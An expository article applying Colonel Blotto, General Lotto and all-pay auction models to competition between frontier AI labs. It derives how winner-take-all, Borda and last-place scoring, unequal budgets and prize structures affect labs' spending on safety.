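# Colonel Blotto and all-pay auction models of competition between AI labs, and what they say about safety effort

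## Contests for rank and the resources AI labs compete for

Colonel Blotto games and all-pay auctions are mathematical models of competition in which rivals spend a scarce resource and their reward depends on who spends more. In a Colonel Blotto game, each player divides a fixed budget among several contests, called battlefields, and whoever commits the most to a battlefield takes its value. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins a single prize, but every bidder pays their own bid. Researchers have applied the two models to elections, lobbying, advertising and patent races.

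The companies that develop frontier AI models (labs, for short) are in a similar position. They compete for a small pool of researchers and for compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run models. A lab's safety effort is the staff, compute and time it devotes to lowering the risk from its models. If customers, investors and recruits reward a lab for being ahead of its rivals and not for being good in any absolute sense, the known equilibria of the two games might give a specific prediction of what happens to that effort. But the work that solved these games was about armies, voters and lobbyists, and it did not apply the theorems to safety effort.

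### The Colonel Blotto game

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) defines the two-player game. Each player has a budget and splits it over the battlefields without seeing the other's choice. The player that commits more to a battlefield wins it, however small the margin. A player's payoff is the total value of the battlefields it wins, so unspent budget is worth nothing. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) extends the rules to any number of players, with tied leaders sharing a battlefield's value equally. A lab's payoff is the sum of w over the battlefields where it leads, where w is a battlefield's weight, or its share of the total reward.

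A small example shows why the game is hard to play. Two labs each have six engineering teams to divide among three equally valuable battlefields, say a coding benchmark, a market for business software and a hiring pool. The even split (2,2,2) loses two of the three to (0,3,3). That split loses two to (1,4,1), which loses to (2,0,4), which loses to (3,1,2), which loses to (4,2,0), which loses to (0,3,3). Every split can be beaten, because it must put two or more teams on at least one battlefield. A rival who knows the split can leave that battlefield empty and place one more team than the lab did on each of the others. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give the same argument for any game with more than two battlefields and a finely divisible budget.

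So a player has to be unpredictable, which it can achieve with a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among allocations at random with set probabilities. In the six-team game, one good rule is to use each of the five splits in the circle above, from (0,3,3) to (4,2,0), one time in five. The lab then commits 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 teams equally often on every battlefield. Against this rule, each of the first four teams a rival places on a battlefield raises the rival's chance of winning there by 20 percentage points, and the next team raises it by only 10. Any split of six with no more than four teams in one place therefore wins 1.5 battlefields on average, and a split with five or six in one place wins fewer. If both labs follow the rule, neither gains by changing its own strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. It is called symmetric because both labs use the same strategy.

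Hart's (2008) solution of the whole-unit game, in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, is based on the same pattern, in which every level from zero to twice the even share is equally likely. This pattern restricts how often a player commits each amount to each battlefield, but it rules out few particular allocations. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024) proved that when the number of battlefields is even and the budget divides equally among them, any split that puts no more than twice the even share on any battlefield belongs to some equilibrium strategy. With 120 units and six battlefields, this includes every allocation with 40 or fewer units on each battlefield. One lab's budget in one year is therefore almost no evidence for or against the theory.

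### What randomising means for a company

A lab can play a mixed strategy in these models without its managers deciding at random how many people work on safety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, the interpretation of mixed strategies is controversial, and several interpretations do not require players to randomize. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, describe a mixed equilibrium either as a steady state in which probabilistic rules govern choices, or as a situation in which players are unsure what their opponents will do. The encyclopedia entry *Mixed Strategy* adds a reading from evolutionary biology, in which each member of a large population always plays one fixed strategy and the probabilities are shares of the population. It also describes a result from the economist John Harsanyi: if each player's payoffs vary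 slightly in ways its rivals cannot fully see, each can make a definite choice, and the frequencies of those choices still approach the mixed equilibrium as the variations shrink.

A recent tournament illustrates the population reading, though its entries were not necessarily in equilibrium. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) collected 205 valid entries, each dividing 100 campaign trips among nine equally valuable states, and matched every entry against every other. Each entrant submitted one fixed split but faced a whole distribution of splits. The winning entry was 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13, which is uneven but does not put all the trips into one or two states.

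For labs, a mixed strategy can represent differences between companies in the same year, or changes within one company from one model release to the next. The first interpretation would be hard to check with real data because there are only a handful of frontier labs. A mixed strategy can also represent rivals' beliefs about a lab, which requires less, since the lab only has to know its own plan while its rivals guess.

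### The all-pay auction

*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out the equilibria when every bidder knows what the prize is worth to the others. Say two labs each value a prize at 10. If one bids 4, the other can win by bidding slightly more, and then the first would do better to raise its bid or bid nothing. No pair of fixed bids is stable. In the only equilibrium, each lab is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 10. Each lab bids 5 on average, so together they spend an average of 10, the full value of the prize, and each has an expected profit of zero.

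Adding a third equal bidder leaves expected profits at zero but makes the bidders' behaviour much less determinate. Baye and colleagues found one symmetric equilibrium and a continuum of asymmetric ones, including one in which the third bidder never bids. Analysts usually pick the symmetric equilibrium when players are alike, but doing so for labs is an assumption that doesn't follow from the theorem.

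A lab can keep whatever it does not bid in the all-pay auction, but it cannot keep unused resources in the Blotto game. The Blotto game therefore suits a research group with a set number of staff or a fixed block of chips better than it suits a company that can return money to shareholders.

Both games also assume that the smallest lead wins everything. In a Tullock contest, by contrast, spending more raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In the usual form, a player that spends x wins with probability x^γ divided by the sum of x^γ over all players. The exponent γ measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. With spending of 6 against 4, the larger spender wins 60% of the time when γ is 1 and about 88% of the time when γ is 5. As Baye and colleagues point out, the all-pay auction is the limit as γ goes to infinity.

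### More than two players, and rewards below first place

Most of the Blotto literature concerns two players. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the game in 1921, in a paper that Boix-Adserà et al. credit with the first description of pure and mixed strategies in game theory. Boix-Adserà et al. and Dagaev et al. date the first solution, for equal budgets and three equal battlefields, to Borel's 1938 work with Jean Ville, while Paarporn and Marden place it in the 1921 paper. In 1950 Gross and Wagner, writing for the US Air Force, introduced the colonel's name. They solved the equal-budget game for any number of battlefields, but the unequal-budget game only for two. The economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equal battlefields in 2006. The difficulty throughout was that a player has to randomise the amount on every battlefield while keeping the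 total equal to a strict budget.

*Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) extended the game beyond two players by relaxing the strict budget, so that candidates' offers to voters need only meet a set average. Game theorists now call a Blotto game with this looser budget a General Lotto game. Boix-Adserà and colleagues later restored the strict budget for several players with equal resources, though not for every set of battlefield values.

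With three or more players, the value of second place matters. *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) describes a family of scoring rules for candidates ranked by voters. First place earns 1 point, last place earns 0, and each place between earns from 0 to 1. In a contest between labs, the same rules score each lab by its rank on a battlefield, and the lab collects those points multiplied by the battlefield's weight.

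If three labs score 90, 89 and 60 on a benchmark, winner-take-all scoring gives them 1, 0 and 0 points. The lab at 89 gets nothing, and the lab at 60 would gain nothing by overtaking it with 89.5. Borda scoring raises the reward by an equal step for each rival beaten, so the labs get 1, ½ and 0 points, and each rival overtaken adds half a point. Last-place scoring gives them 1, 1 and 0 points. The leader could have stopped at 61 for the same reward, and only the bottom lab can gain by improving.

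These differences affect whether labs spread out or bunch together. Myerson reports a result by Gary Cox about candidates who choose between two positions. All of them can ignore the voters who prefer the less popular position as long as those voters' share is at most the average of the point values. For three candidates, that average is 1/3 under winner-take-all scoring, 1/2 under Borda scoring and 2/3 under last-place scoring.

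Neither Cox nor Myerson applied this to companies, but the same arithmetic works. Suppose three labs each present themselves as either fast or careful, and a share Q of customers prefers careful labs. If all three are fast, each earns the average of the point values. A lab that alone switches to careful comes first with the share Q and last with everyone else, so it earns Q per customer. Under winner-take-all scoring, the lab earns more by switching once Q passes a third, while under last-place scoring Q must pass two thirds. A market that rewards only the favourite can therefore leave more room for a safety specialist than one that punishes only the worst. The calculation assumes that being careful costs nothing and that customers can tell which labs are careful, and both assumptions matter a good deal in practice.

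### Three ways safety can enter

Modellers can treat safety effort as a battlefield with its own ranking, as spending that competes with other uses of the budget, or as protection against a common hazard, which is the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every lab whichever lab caused it. The classical results directly cover only the ranked battlefield. The other two treatments require additions to the model, and the conclusions depend on those additions.

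If an outside body ranks labs on safety and customers or regulators act on the ranking, safety becomes another battlefield and the theorems apply unchanged. In the equal-budget equilibria of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, a battlefield's average share of the budget equals its weight, so a safety ranking that carried a tenth of the reward would draw a tenth of each lab's budget on average. However, the ranking rewards labs for their relative position, so three labs with 6, 4 and 2 teams on safety earn the same safety points as three with 3, 2 and 1. It also rewards only the safety work it measures.

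Much safety work does nothing for a lab's rank but uses people and chips that could improve it. In a plain Blotto game, the equilibrium amount of such work is zero because resources off the battlefields are worth nothing to the player. If a lab in the six-team game moves one team to unranked safety work, while its rival keeps all six in the contest and plays the equilibrium mix, the lab wins 1.3 battlefields on average instead of 1.5. It will accept that loss only if something outside the contest makes safety worth having, such as legal liability or its owners' convictions. For all-pay auctions, Baye and colleagues show that a bidder with a higher cost per unit of effort behaves exactly like one who values the prize less. A lab whose safety checks slow every unit of progress would therefore compete as if it wanted to win less than its rivals do.

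The classical Blotto payoffs cannot represent a hazard that both labs share, because the rewards in the two-player game always add up to the same total, whatever the players do. Suppose, as an illustration that goes beyond the published results, that the two labs in the six-team game face a 20% chance of an accident that wipes out the reward for both. Each then expects 0.8 times 1.5 battlefields, or 1.2. If only one lab moves a team to preventing the accident, that lab expects 1.3 times the chance that no accident happens, which exceeds 1.2 only if the team cuts the risk to below about 7.7%. If both labs move a team, the contest stays even at five against five, and any reduction in the risk leaves both better off.

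## Several labs with fixed budgets: winner-take-all and Borda scoring compared

With more than two labs, a lab may still earn something for coming second on a battlefield, and the size of that reward changes how labs spend. Suppose there are k labs, each with a budget of 1, so that spending on a battlefield is also a share of the budget. The battlefield weights sum to 1, and F(x) is the probability that a lab commits x or less to a battlefield of weight w. The calculations are simplest in the General Lotto game, where each lab has to meet its budget only on average. A strict budget changes some of the results in ways that matter for safety.

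### The winner-take-all equilibrium

Under winner-take-all scoring, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the labs are in equilibrium if each draws its spending on a battlefield from

F(x) = (x/(kw))^(1/(k−1)), for x between 0 and kw.

To check this, consider one lab whose k−1 rivals all follow the rule. If it commits x, it beats any one rival with probability F(x). The rivals draw independently, so it beats all of them with probability F(x)^(k−1), which is x/(kw). Multiplying by the reward w gives an expected reward of x/k, which doesn't depend on w. Each unit of budget therefore earns 1/k on every battlefield until the lab has committed kw there. It is then certain to win, so committing more adds nothing.

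So a lab with a budget of 1 cannot earn more than 1/k. It earns exactly 1/k by following the rule, because k identical labs share a total reward of 1, so no lab gains by deviating.

The rule also meets the budget on average. To follow it, a lab draws a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and commits kw·u^(k−1) to the battlefield. The average of u^(k−1) is 1/k, so the lab commits w on average, and these averages add up to 1, the whole budget, across the battlefields. With five labs (k = 5) and a battlefield that carries a tenth of the reward (w = 0.1), each lab commits between zero and half of its budget, and a tenth on average.

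Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplayer General Lotto Blotto game*, reach the same formula from the other direction, starting from the condition that a unit of budget must earn the same on every battlefield and solving for the largest amount a player would commit to each. In their motivating example, which is close to the AI industry, research groups and companies divide a fixed amount of computing power among machine-learning competitions, and whoever uses the most on a task wins it.

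### Borda and last-place scoring

Myerson's 1993 election model covers rank-scoring rules in general. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) solves a contest with the same structure for any set of rank-based prizes. Each contestant has a fixed average performance but can choose how widely its performance varies around it. If "performance" means spending on one battlefield, this result gives the equilibrium for all three scoring rules.

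In a symmetric equilibrium, no lab can commit any single amount with positive probability, because its rivals would then commit slightly more. Expected points must also rise in a straight line with spending, or a lab could do better by shifting probability towards the amounts that earn more than the line. The line runs from 0 points for a lab that commits nothing, and so is certain to come last, to 1 point for a lab that commits the top amount, and so is certain to come first.

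Because the labs are identical, each earns the average point value, s. A lab that spends the average amount, w, must therefore earn s, and a straight line from zero through that point reaches 1 when spending is w/s. Since s is 1/k under winner-take-all scoring, 1/2 under Borda scoring and (k−1)/k under last-place scoring, maximum spending is kw, 2w and kw/(k−1) respectively.

Under Borda scoring, a lab that commits x beats each of its k−1 rivals with probability F(x), and each rival beaten is worth 1/(k−1) of a point. The lab therefore expects F(x) points, so F must be the straight line, which means that every amount between 0 and 2w is equally likely. Under last-place scoring, a lab earns its point unless all its rivals commit more, which happens with probability (1−F(x))^(k−1). Its expected points are 1 − (1−F(x))^(k−1), and setting this equal to the straight line gives F(x) = 1 − (1 −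 (k−1)x/(kw))^(1/(k−1)).

Under Borda scoring, the symmetric equilibria don't depend on the number of labs. A Borda score is the fraction of rivals that a lab beats, so a lab's total payoff is the average of its payoffs in k−1 two-player Blotto games, one against each rival, with the same allocation in all of them. If every rival uses the same mixed strategy, those games are identical, and a strategy is a best reply in the k-lab contest exactly when it is a best reply in the two-player game. The k-lab contest and the two-player game therefore have the same symmetric equilibria. For example, the rule that chooses among five splits of six engineering teams is an equilibrium for two labs, and also for five or fifty. The argument also holds with a strict budget.

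The average point value, s, also determines whether labs would invest in something of general use. Myerson's 1999 lecture compares a public good worth B euros to every voter with cash that averages 1 euro per voter, at the same total cost. If all the other candidates promise the public good, one candidate can offer slightly more than B euros each to slightly less than a fraction 1/B of the voters and nothing to the rest. That candidate ranks first with this group and last with everyone else. The public good can beat this offer only if B exceeds 1/s.

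For labs, the equivalent of the public good could be reliability work that improves a model for every customer. With five labs and many small battlefields, this work would be stable under winner-take-all scoring only if it were worth more than five times as much as targeted spending. The threshold falls to twice as much under Borda scoring and 1.25 times as much under last-place scoring. Myerson made the argument about government budgets, so applying it to reliability extends it.

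### Average spending on a ranked safety battlefield

None of these papers applies its formulas to safety, but doing so takes only a few steps. Suppose one battlefield is a public safety ranking with weight w. In the symmetric Lotto equilibrium, labs spend an average share w of their budgets on it under all three scoring rules. If they spent a smaller share on safety and more elsewhere, a unit of budget would earn more points on safety than on the other battlefields, and every lab would want to move spending there. The returns are equal only when average spending is proportional to weight.

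Neither the number of labs nor the amount of danger affects this average. If models became ten times as dangerous while customers, investors and regulators still gave the safety ranking a tenth of the total reward, the labs would still spend a tenth of their budgets on safety, on average. Danger affects spending only if it leads those people to raise w. Larger budgets do raise the absolute amount, so doubling every lab's budget would double the staff and chips devoted to safety.

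Sometimes a lab's safety decision is closer to a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to enter a certification scheme. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also solve a game in which each player picks a limited number of battlefields to enter, and the entrants on each battlefield share its value. As the number of players grows, the probability that a player enters a battlefield approaches roughly the battlefield's weight times the number of entries the player can make. A lab with three entries would enter a scheme that carried a tenth of the total reward about 30% of the time. With fewer players, the less valuable battlefields attract fewer entries than this, so labs in a small industry would enter a low-weight safety scheme less often.

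The average w is a weaker prediction for any single lab. When rivals play their equilibrium strategies, a unit of budget adds the same expected value on every battlefield, so a lab can spend nothing on safety without lowering its expected total. Suppose five labs compete under winner-take-all scoring on ten equal battlefields, one of which is safety. A lab that spends nothing on safety and a ninth of its budget on each of the other nine wins each of those with probability 2/9. Its expected total is 0.2, the same as it would get by following the equilibrium rule.

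Only the rivals' reactions discourage this. If one lab ignored safety permanently, each of the others would face three serious competitors on that battlefield instead of four, and would gain by moving resources there. Catonini (2015), in *Skewing the odds*, raises the same difficulty about a contest for rank-based rewards. Any distribution of performance within the equilibrium range is a best reply to the equilibrium, so there is no "obvious way to play the game". No lab would gain by leaving the industry's equilibrium pattern of spending, but the equilibrium doesn't give each lab a reason of its own to keep to it.

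### What the scoring rule changes

Average spending is the same under both scoring rules, but the spread around that average differs. The table gives the equilibrium for five labs on a single battlefield, with amounts as multiples of the average, w.

| Five labs | Winner-take-all | Borda | Last-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest amount a lab would commit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Median amount | 0.31 | 1 | 1.17 |
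| Labs that commit less than a tenth of the average | 38% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected lowest of the five | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Expected highest of the five | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.24 |

If the safety ranking accounts for a tenth of the reward, labs in all three columns spend 10% of their budgets on safety on average. But the lab that spends least on safety puts in about 0.4% of its budget under winner-take-all scoring, compared with 3.3% under Borda scoring.

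Gary Cox's distinction between best-rewarding and worst-punishing rules, which Myerson sets out in the 1999 lecture, explains the pattern. Under a best-rewarding rule, a competitor gains more by moving up near the top of the ranking than near the bottom. Under a worst-punishing rule, the reverse is true. Winner-take-all scoring is purely best-rewarding, so modest safety effort is nearly worthless, and labs alternate between very little and a great deal. Last-place scoring is purely worst-punishing, so most labs commit slightly more than the average. Borda scoring is exactly balanced between the two. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given number of contestants, winner-take-all prizes produce the widest spread of effort of any rank-based prizes, and last-place prizes produce the narrowest.

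They also prove that spread increases when more contestants compete for the same number of winning places. Under winner-take-all scoring, the share of labs that spend less than a tenth of the average on a battlefield is 5% with two labs, 18% with three, 38% with five and 60% with ten. Under Borda scoring it is 5% in every case. A new competitor therefore leaves average safety spending unchanged, but makes near-total neglect of safety more common under winner-take-all scoring.

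Whether the spread is harmful depends on how safety spending reduces risk. Suppose a lab's chance of causing an accident halves with every additional w it spends on safety. If all five labs spent exactly w, half of the original risk would remain. In the equilibria above, the average lab keeps about 66% of its original risk under winner-take-all scoring, 54% under Borda scoring and 52% under last-place scoring. Average spending is the same in every case, but uneven spending leaves more risk because cutting a lab's spending from w to zero raises its risk by more than doubling it to 2w lowers it.

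The comparison reverses if safety work consists mainly of discoveries that every lab can use, because the largest effort then matters most, and the table shows that winner-take-all scoring produces the largest one. Fang and colleagues state the rule more generally. A wider spread in performance is better for society when welfare is a convex function of each contestant's performance, meaning that each improvement adds more benefit than the last, as in a research contest where only the best design gets used. When benefits diminish instead, a narrower spread is better. Preventing accidents inside each company looks more like a case of diminishing benefits, while published safety research is closer to the research contest. A ranking that rewarded only the top lab might suit research prizes better than operational safety.

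Fang and colleagues tested the predictions about spread with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a probability distribution by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50. Higher scores used more of a fixed budget, which limited the average score to at most 9. The computer drew a score for each student from the chosen distribution and awarded prizes by rank within the group. The students played 20 rounds.

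In groups of four, the standard deviation of the chosen distributions averaged 9.2 when only first place won a prize, 5.4 when prizes rose in equal steps and 3.8 when everyone but the bottom player received the same prize. The theory predicted 10.2, 5.2 and 3.4. Adding two players to a two-player winner-take-all contest raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2, also as predicted. However, the students' winner-take-all distributions were much less lopsided than predicted, with a skewness of 0.40 compared with 1.06 in equilibrium.

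This is good evidence that the prizes affect the spread in the predicted direction. The experimenters fixed the average themselves and gave each group only one battlefield, so the experiment did not test whether players would devote a share w to a battlefield of weight w.

### When a strict budget can be met

The General Lotto game lets a lab overspend in one year and make up for it in another, which a lab with a set number of staff can't do. *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (Jayanti, 2021) gives the example of a player with a budget of 1 who commits 1 to each of two battlefields half of the time and nothing to either the other half. The player's total is always 2 or 0, which averages to 1 but never equals it. To keep to a strict budget, the lab has to link its draws so that a large commitment on one battlefield always goes with small ones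 elsewhere, while the commitment on each battlefield still follows F. Mathematicians call such a link a coupling.

For three labs and three equal battlefields, a lab can carry out the coupling of Boix-Adserà and colleagues by picking a random point on the surface of a ball of radius 1 and using the squares of the point's three coordinates as its budget shares. The squares always add up to 1. Each coordinate is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so its square follows exactly the winner-take-all rule for three labs.

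The construction for more battlefields converts the point on the ball into a list of numbers, one for each battlefield. The conversion preserves the sum of squares and scales each number to fit its battlefield's weight. It works for three labs if no battlefield carries more than a third of the reward.

With more than three labs, their theorem requires that the battlefields can be divided into as many groups of equal total value as there are labs. For example, with five labs and ten equal battlefields, each lab would pair up the battlefields, draw five random shares that add up to 1, and give one share to each pair. Jayanti extends the method to any number of equal players competing over a continuum of infinitely small battlefields, which might represent a large population of customers.

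The same couplings also solve the game under last-place scoring, although this result isn't in the papers. If the winner-take-all rule assigns an amount a to a battlefield, a lab can commit (kw − a)/(k−1) to it instead. These amounts also add up to 1, and each follows the last-place rule.

Under a fixed budget, a lab that wins on capability tends to spend less on safety. With three labs and three equal battlefields, two for capability and one for safety, each lab spends an average of a third of its budget on safety. Under winner-take-all scoring, the lab that wins a particular capability battlefield has outspent the other two there, using an average of 0.6 of its budget. That leaves 0.4 for the other two battlefields, so if it treats them alike, it spends an average of 0.20 on safety. Under Borda scoring, the top spender on that battlefield uses an average of 0.5 there, which leaves 0.25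 for safety. Under last-place scoring, it has 0.275 left for safety.

These numbers come from extending the published equilibria and are not results from the papers. They matter because the lab that leads on capability may also have the riskiest models, and an industry average would overstate how much that lab spends on safety. The gap shrinks as the number of battlefields grows. With nine equal battlefields and winner-take-all scoring, the winner of a capability battlefield spends 0.10 of its budget on safety, compared with an average of 0.11.

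A more serious problem arises when one battlefield carries too much of the total reward. No lab can commit more than its whole budget, so the winner-take-all formula fails when kw exceeds 1. With five labs, a market that carried a quarter of the reward would require commitments of up to 1.25 budgets. An equilibrium still exists, but the formula doesn't describe it, and the labs may not spend a share w of their budgets on safety.

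Boix-Adserà and colleagues give the extreme case of two players and a single battlefield, where both spend everything they have. The same reasoning applies to two labs with several battlefields, one of which carries 60% of the reward. If both labs spend everything on that battlefield, they tie everywhere and each earns half the total. A lab that holds anything back loses the 60% and can win at most the remaining 40%. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both labs spend everything on the dominant battlefield and nothing on a safety ranking worth a tenth of the reward.

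Borda contests have the same symmetric equilibria as two-player games, so under Borda scoring this collapse occurs for any number of labs once a single battlefield carries more than half of the reward. Under winner-take-all scoring with five labs, committing everything to one battlefield is an equilibrium only if that battlefield carries at least 80% of the reward, because a lab that deviates can win all the others. Borda scoring is therefore better at preventing neglect of safety when rewards are spread over many battlefields, but it can be worse when one market carries most of the reward.

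Under last-place scoring, the herd can form at even lower weights. With five labs, all of them can commit their whole budgets to a battlefield worth slightly more than a fifth of the reward. Any lab that holds back finishes alone in last place there and loses more than it gains elsewhere. The herd may be only one of several equilibria in that case.

### Labs with unequal budgets

Suppose two labs have budgets of 1 and 0.6. In the General Lotto equilibrium that Liu and colleagues state, the stronger lab is equally likely to commit any amount from 0 to 2w on each battlefield. The weaker lab commits nothing with probability 0.4 and otherwise follows the same rule. In general, the weaker lab commits nothing with probability one minus the ratio of its budget to the stronger lab's.

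The weaker lab would gain nothing by spreading its budget thinly over every battlefield. On the 60% of battlefields where it competes, it matches its rival and wins half the time, so it takes 30% of the total value. Paarporn and Marden give the general result that a weaker player with budget X wins X/(2Y) of the value against a rival with budget Y.

According to Paarporn and Marden, Roberson's strict-budget solution gives the same payoffs as a budget that holds only on average when the ratio of the weaker lab's budget to the stronger lab's is at least 2/n, where n is the number of equal battlefields. With budgets of 1 and 0.6, this requires at least four battlefields. With only three, the weaker lab wins less than 30% because it loses the flexibility of the average budget.

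If one of the battlefields is a safety ranking, both labs still spend an average share w of their own budgets on it. But the weaker lab spends nothing on safety 40% of the time, whereas two equal labs would almost never do so. A weaker lab that drops its safety work for a year therefore doesn't necessarily value safety less than its rival, since the model gives both labs the same preferences.

The stronger lab also loses less by doing safety work that no one ranks. If it moves 0.1 from the contest to such work, its share of the value falls from 70% to about 67%. If the weaker lab moves the same amount, its share falls from 30% to 25%.

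With three or more labs, the scoring rule affects how often a poorer lab stays out. Liu and colleagues show that on a winner-take-all battlefield, a lab poorer than the top two commits either nothing or at least a minimum amount, which is higher for poorer labs. If two labs have budgets of 1 and a third has 0.6, solving the paper's equations gives the result that the third lab stays out of about 68% of battlefields. Where it does compete, it commits at least 1.19w, which is more than the richer labs commit on average.

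Under Borda scoring, the two-lab strategies remain an equilibrium for these three labs, so the third lab stays out of the safety ranking only 40% of the time. When only first place counts, a second strong rival makes a smaller lab stay out much more often.

So far all the labs have agreed on how much each battlefield is worth. Real labs probably don't, since a company that sells to banks has more to gain from a safety ranking than one that sells entertainment. Liu and colleagues prove that if no two labs agree on the relative value of two battlefields, at most three labs can compete on both. So with five such labs, for any given capability battlefield, at least two labs must abandon either that battlefield or the safety ranking, though the theorem doesn't determine which.

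They also show that with very many players, each one competes on little more than one battlefield on average. The result doesn't constrain today's frontier labs, because with five players and three battlefields, the theorem only limits the average to about 3.3 battlefields per player, which is more than the three available.

Unequal budgets can also leave average spending undetermined. In an example from the same paper, three players with budgets of 10, 6 and 6 compete on two equally valuable battlefields. In one equilibrium, every player divides its budget evenly. In another, one of the smaller players spends 4 on the first battlefield and 2 on the second, while the other does the opposite. If the second battlefield were a safety ranking, a lab with a budget of 6 might spend a third, half or two thirds of it on safety, even with the same weights and rivals.

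## An all-pay auction for artificial general intelligence

Unlike a lab with a fixed budget, a company that can raise or return money has to decide how much to spend on the race in total, and an all-pay auction models that decision. This matters for safety because a lab with plenty of money can spend more on capability without taking resources away from safety.

### Why equal labs expect no profit

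Suppose k labs each value a single prize at v, and F(x) is the probability that a lab bids x or less. A lab that bids x beats all its rivals with probability F(x)^(k−1), so its expected profit is v·F(x)^(k−1) − x. Every bid a lab uses in equilibrium must earn the same expected profit, or the lab would drop the less profitable ones.

In the symmetric equilibrium that Baye and colleagues describe, bids range from 0 to v without gaps. A lab that bids almost nothing is almost certain to lose, so it earns a profit of zero. All its other bids must then earn zero as well, which means that v·F(x)^(k−1) = x and therefore

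F(x) = (x/v)^(1/(k−1)), for x between 0 and v.

Together the labs receive a prize worth v and make no profit, so their bids must add up to v on average. With five labs and a prize of 100, each lab bids 20 on average, but half of all bids are below 6.25. The winner pays about 56 on average and gains 44, while the four losers lose 44 between them. (People in laboratory experiments usually bid more than the theory predicts.)

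Because equal labs expect zero profit, they would lose nothing on average if a regulator barred them from the contest for carelessness. The threat of exclusion would therefore be a weak safety policy, though a fine would still work.

In one of the asymmetric equilibria for three equal labs and a prize of 100, one lab bids nothing half the time and otherwise bids at least 25. The other two bid aggressively enough below 25 that the first lab can't gain by bidding there. With five equal labs, as many as three can stay out permanently. Total bids still average 100, and a lab that gives up the race earns no less than one that stays in.

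### The cost of a bid and the scarcity of a budget

The formula for F is the winner-take-all rule for labs with fixed budgets, with v in place of kw. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) explain the connection for two players in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*. A player with a fixed budget pays nothing to use it, but whatever it commits to one battlefield is unavailable for the others. An extra unit of budget therefore has a value, called its shadow price. On each battlefield, the player bids as if it were in an all-pay auction where each unit costs the shadow price.

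For k equal labs, each with a budget of 1, a unit of budget earns 1/k, so the shadow price is 1/k. A battlefield with reward w is then worth w/(1/k) = kw units of budget. Substituting kw for v in the auction formula gives the Lotto rule. Hart's *Allocation Games with Caps* works in the other direction, using the Lotto solutions to reduce all-pay auctions to simpler games about expenditure.

When rewards change, total spending adjusts in the auction because the price of a bid is fixed. Total spending is fixed in the Blotto game, so the shadow price adjusts instead. Suppose a safety ranking offers rewards of 10 and several capability contests offer 90 in total. Labs with fixed budgets would spend 10% of their budgets on the safety ranking, while labs with unlimited money would spend a combined 10 on it. If the capability rewards double to 180, labs with fixed budgets reduce the share they spend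 on safety to about 5%. Labs with unlimited money double their capability spending and still spend 10 on safety.

### Several prizes

Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues (2020), in *All-Pay Auctions with Heterogeneous Prizes and Partially Asymmetric Players*, credit Barut and Kovenock (1998) with an early analysis of auctions with several prizes. When the bidders are equal, the argument used for single-prize auctions needs only a small change. A lab that bids almost nothing finishes last and receives the last prize, so every other bid must earn a profit equal to the value of that prize. If the last prize is worth nothing, total spending equals the total value of the prizes.

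Five labs that compete for 100 in prizes therefore spend 100 in total on average, whether first place takes everything or the prizes are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The second set of prizes is Borda scoring, so each lab's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 40, twice the average, as it is with fixed budgets. The median bid is then 20, compared with 6.25 when only first place wins a prize. If the first four places each win 25, the median rises to 23.4, although the average bid is 20 in all three cases.

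The amount a lab is sure to receive doesn't affect its bid. If the five prizes were 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, they would still add up to 100, but each lab would be sure of at least 10. The labs would compete only for the remaining 50 and spend 50 in total. So when a market supports even the last-placed lab, labs spend less on the race than the market's total size suggests.

The same thing happens when there are as many prizes as strong labs. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, two strong players value the first prize at 10 and the second at 5, and a weak player values them at 4 and 2. In equilibrium the weak player stays out, so each strong player is sure of at least the second prize. The strong players compete only over the difference of 5, and each bids 2.5 on average and expects a profit of 5. With a third strong player, there would be more equal players than prizes, and expected profits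 would fall to zero.

Total effort is the same under different prize structures only if each unit of effort costs as much as the last. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) prove in *Turning Up the Heat* that when each extra unit costs more than the last, making the prizes more unequal always reduces effort. Suppose, for example, that the cost of effort is its square. The five labs still spend 100 in total, but average effort is 3.3 units per lab under winner-take-all scoring and 4.2 under Borda scoring. Winner-take-all scoring produces less effort because labs pay for a few very large, inefficient efforts. Costs probably rise this way when labs draw on a small pool of researchers, so a winner-take-all race doesn't necessarily produce the most capability work.

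### Unequal labs

Now suppose two labs compete for one prize, which is worth 100 to the stronger lab and 60 to the weaker. The weaker lab will never bid more than 60, so the stronger can guarantee itself a profit of 40 by bidding 60. Every other bid it makes must then earn 40 too, even one close to zero, which is possible only if the weaker lab bids nothing 40% of the time.

The stronger lab bids any amount between 0 and 60 with equal probability and spends 30 on average. The weaker lab spends 18 on average, which brings the average total to 48. Two labs that each valued the prize at 60 would spend a total of 60 on average. Making one of them stronger reduces total spending because it discourages the other.

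The 40% figure also appears in the Blotto game between labs with budgets of 1 and 0.6. Kovenock and Roberson's shadow prices explain why. An extra unit of budget is worth 0.5 to the poorer lab and 0.3 to the richer one, so the poorer lab behaves as if it valued each battlefield 60% as much as its rival does.

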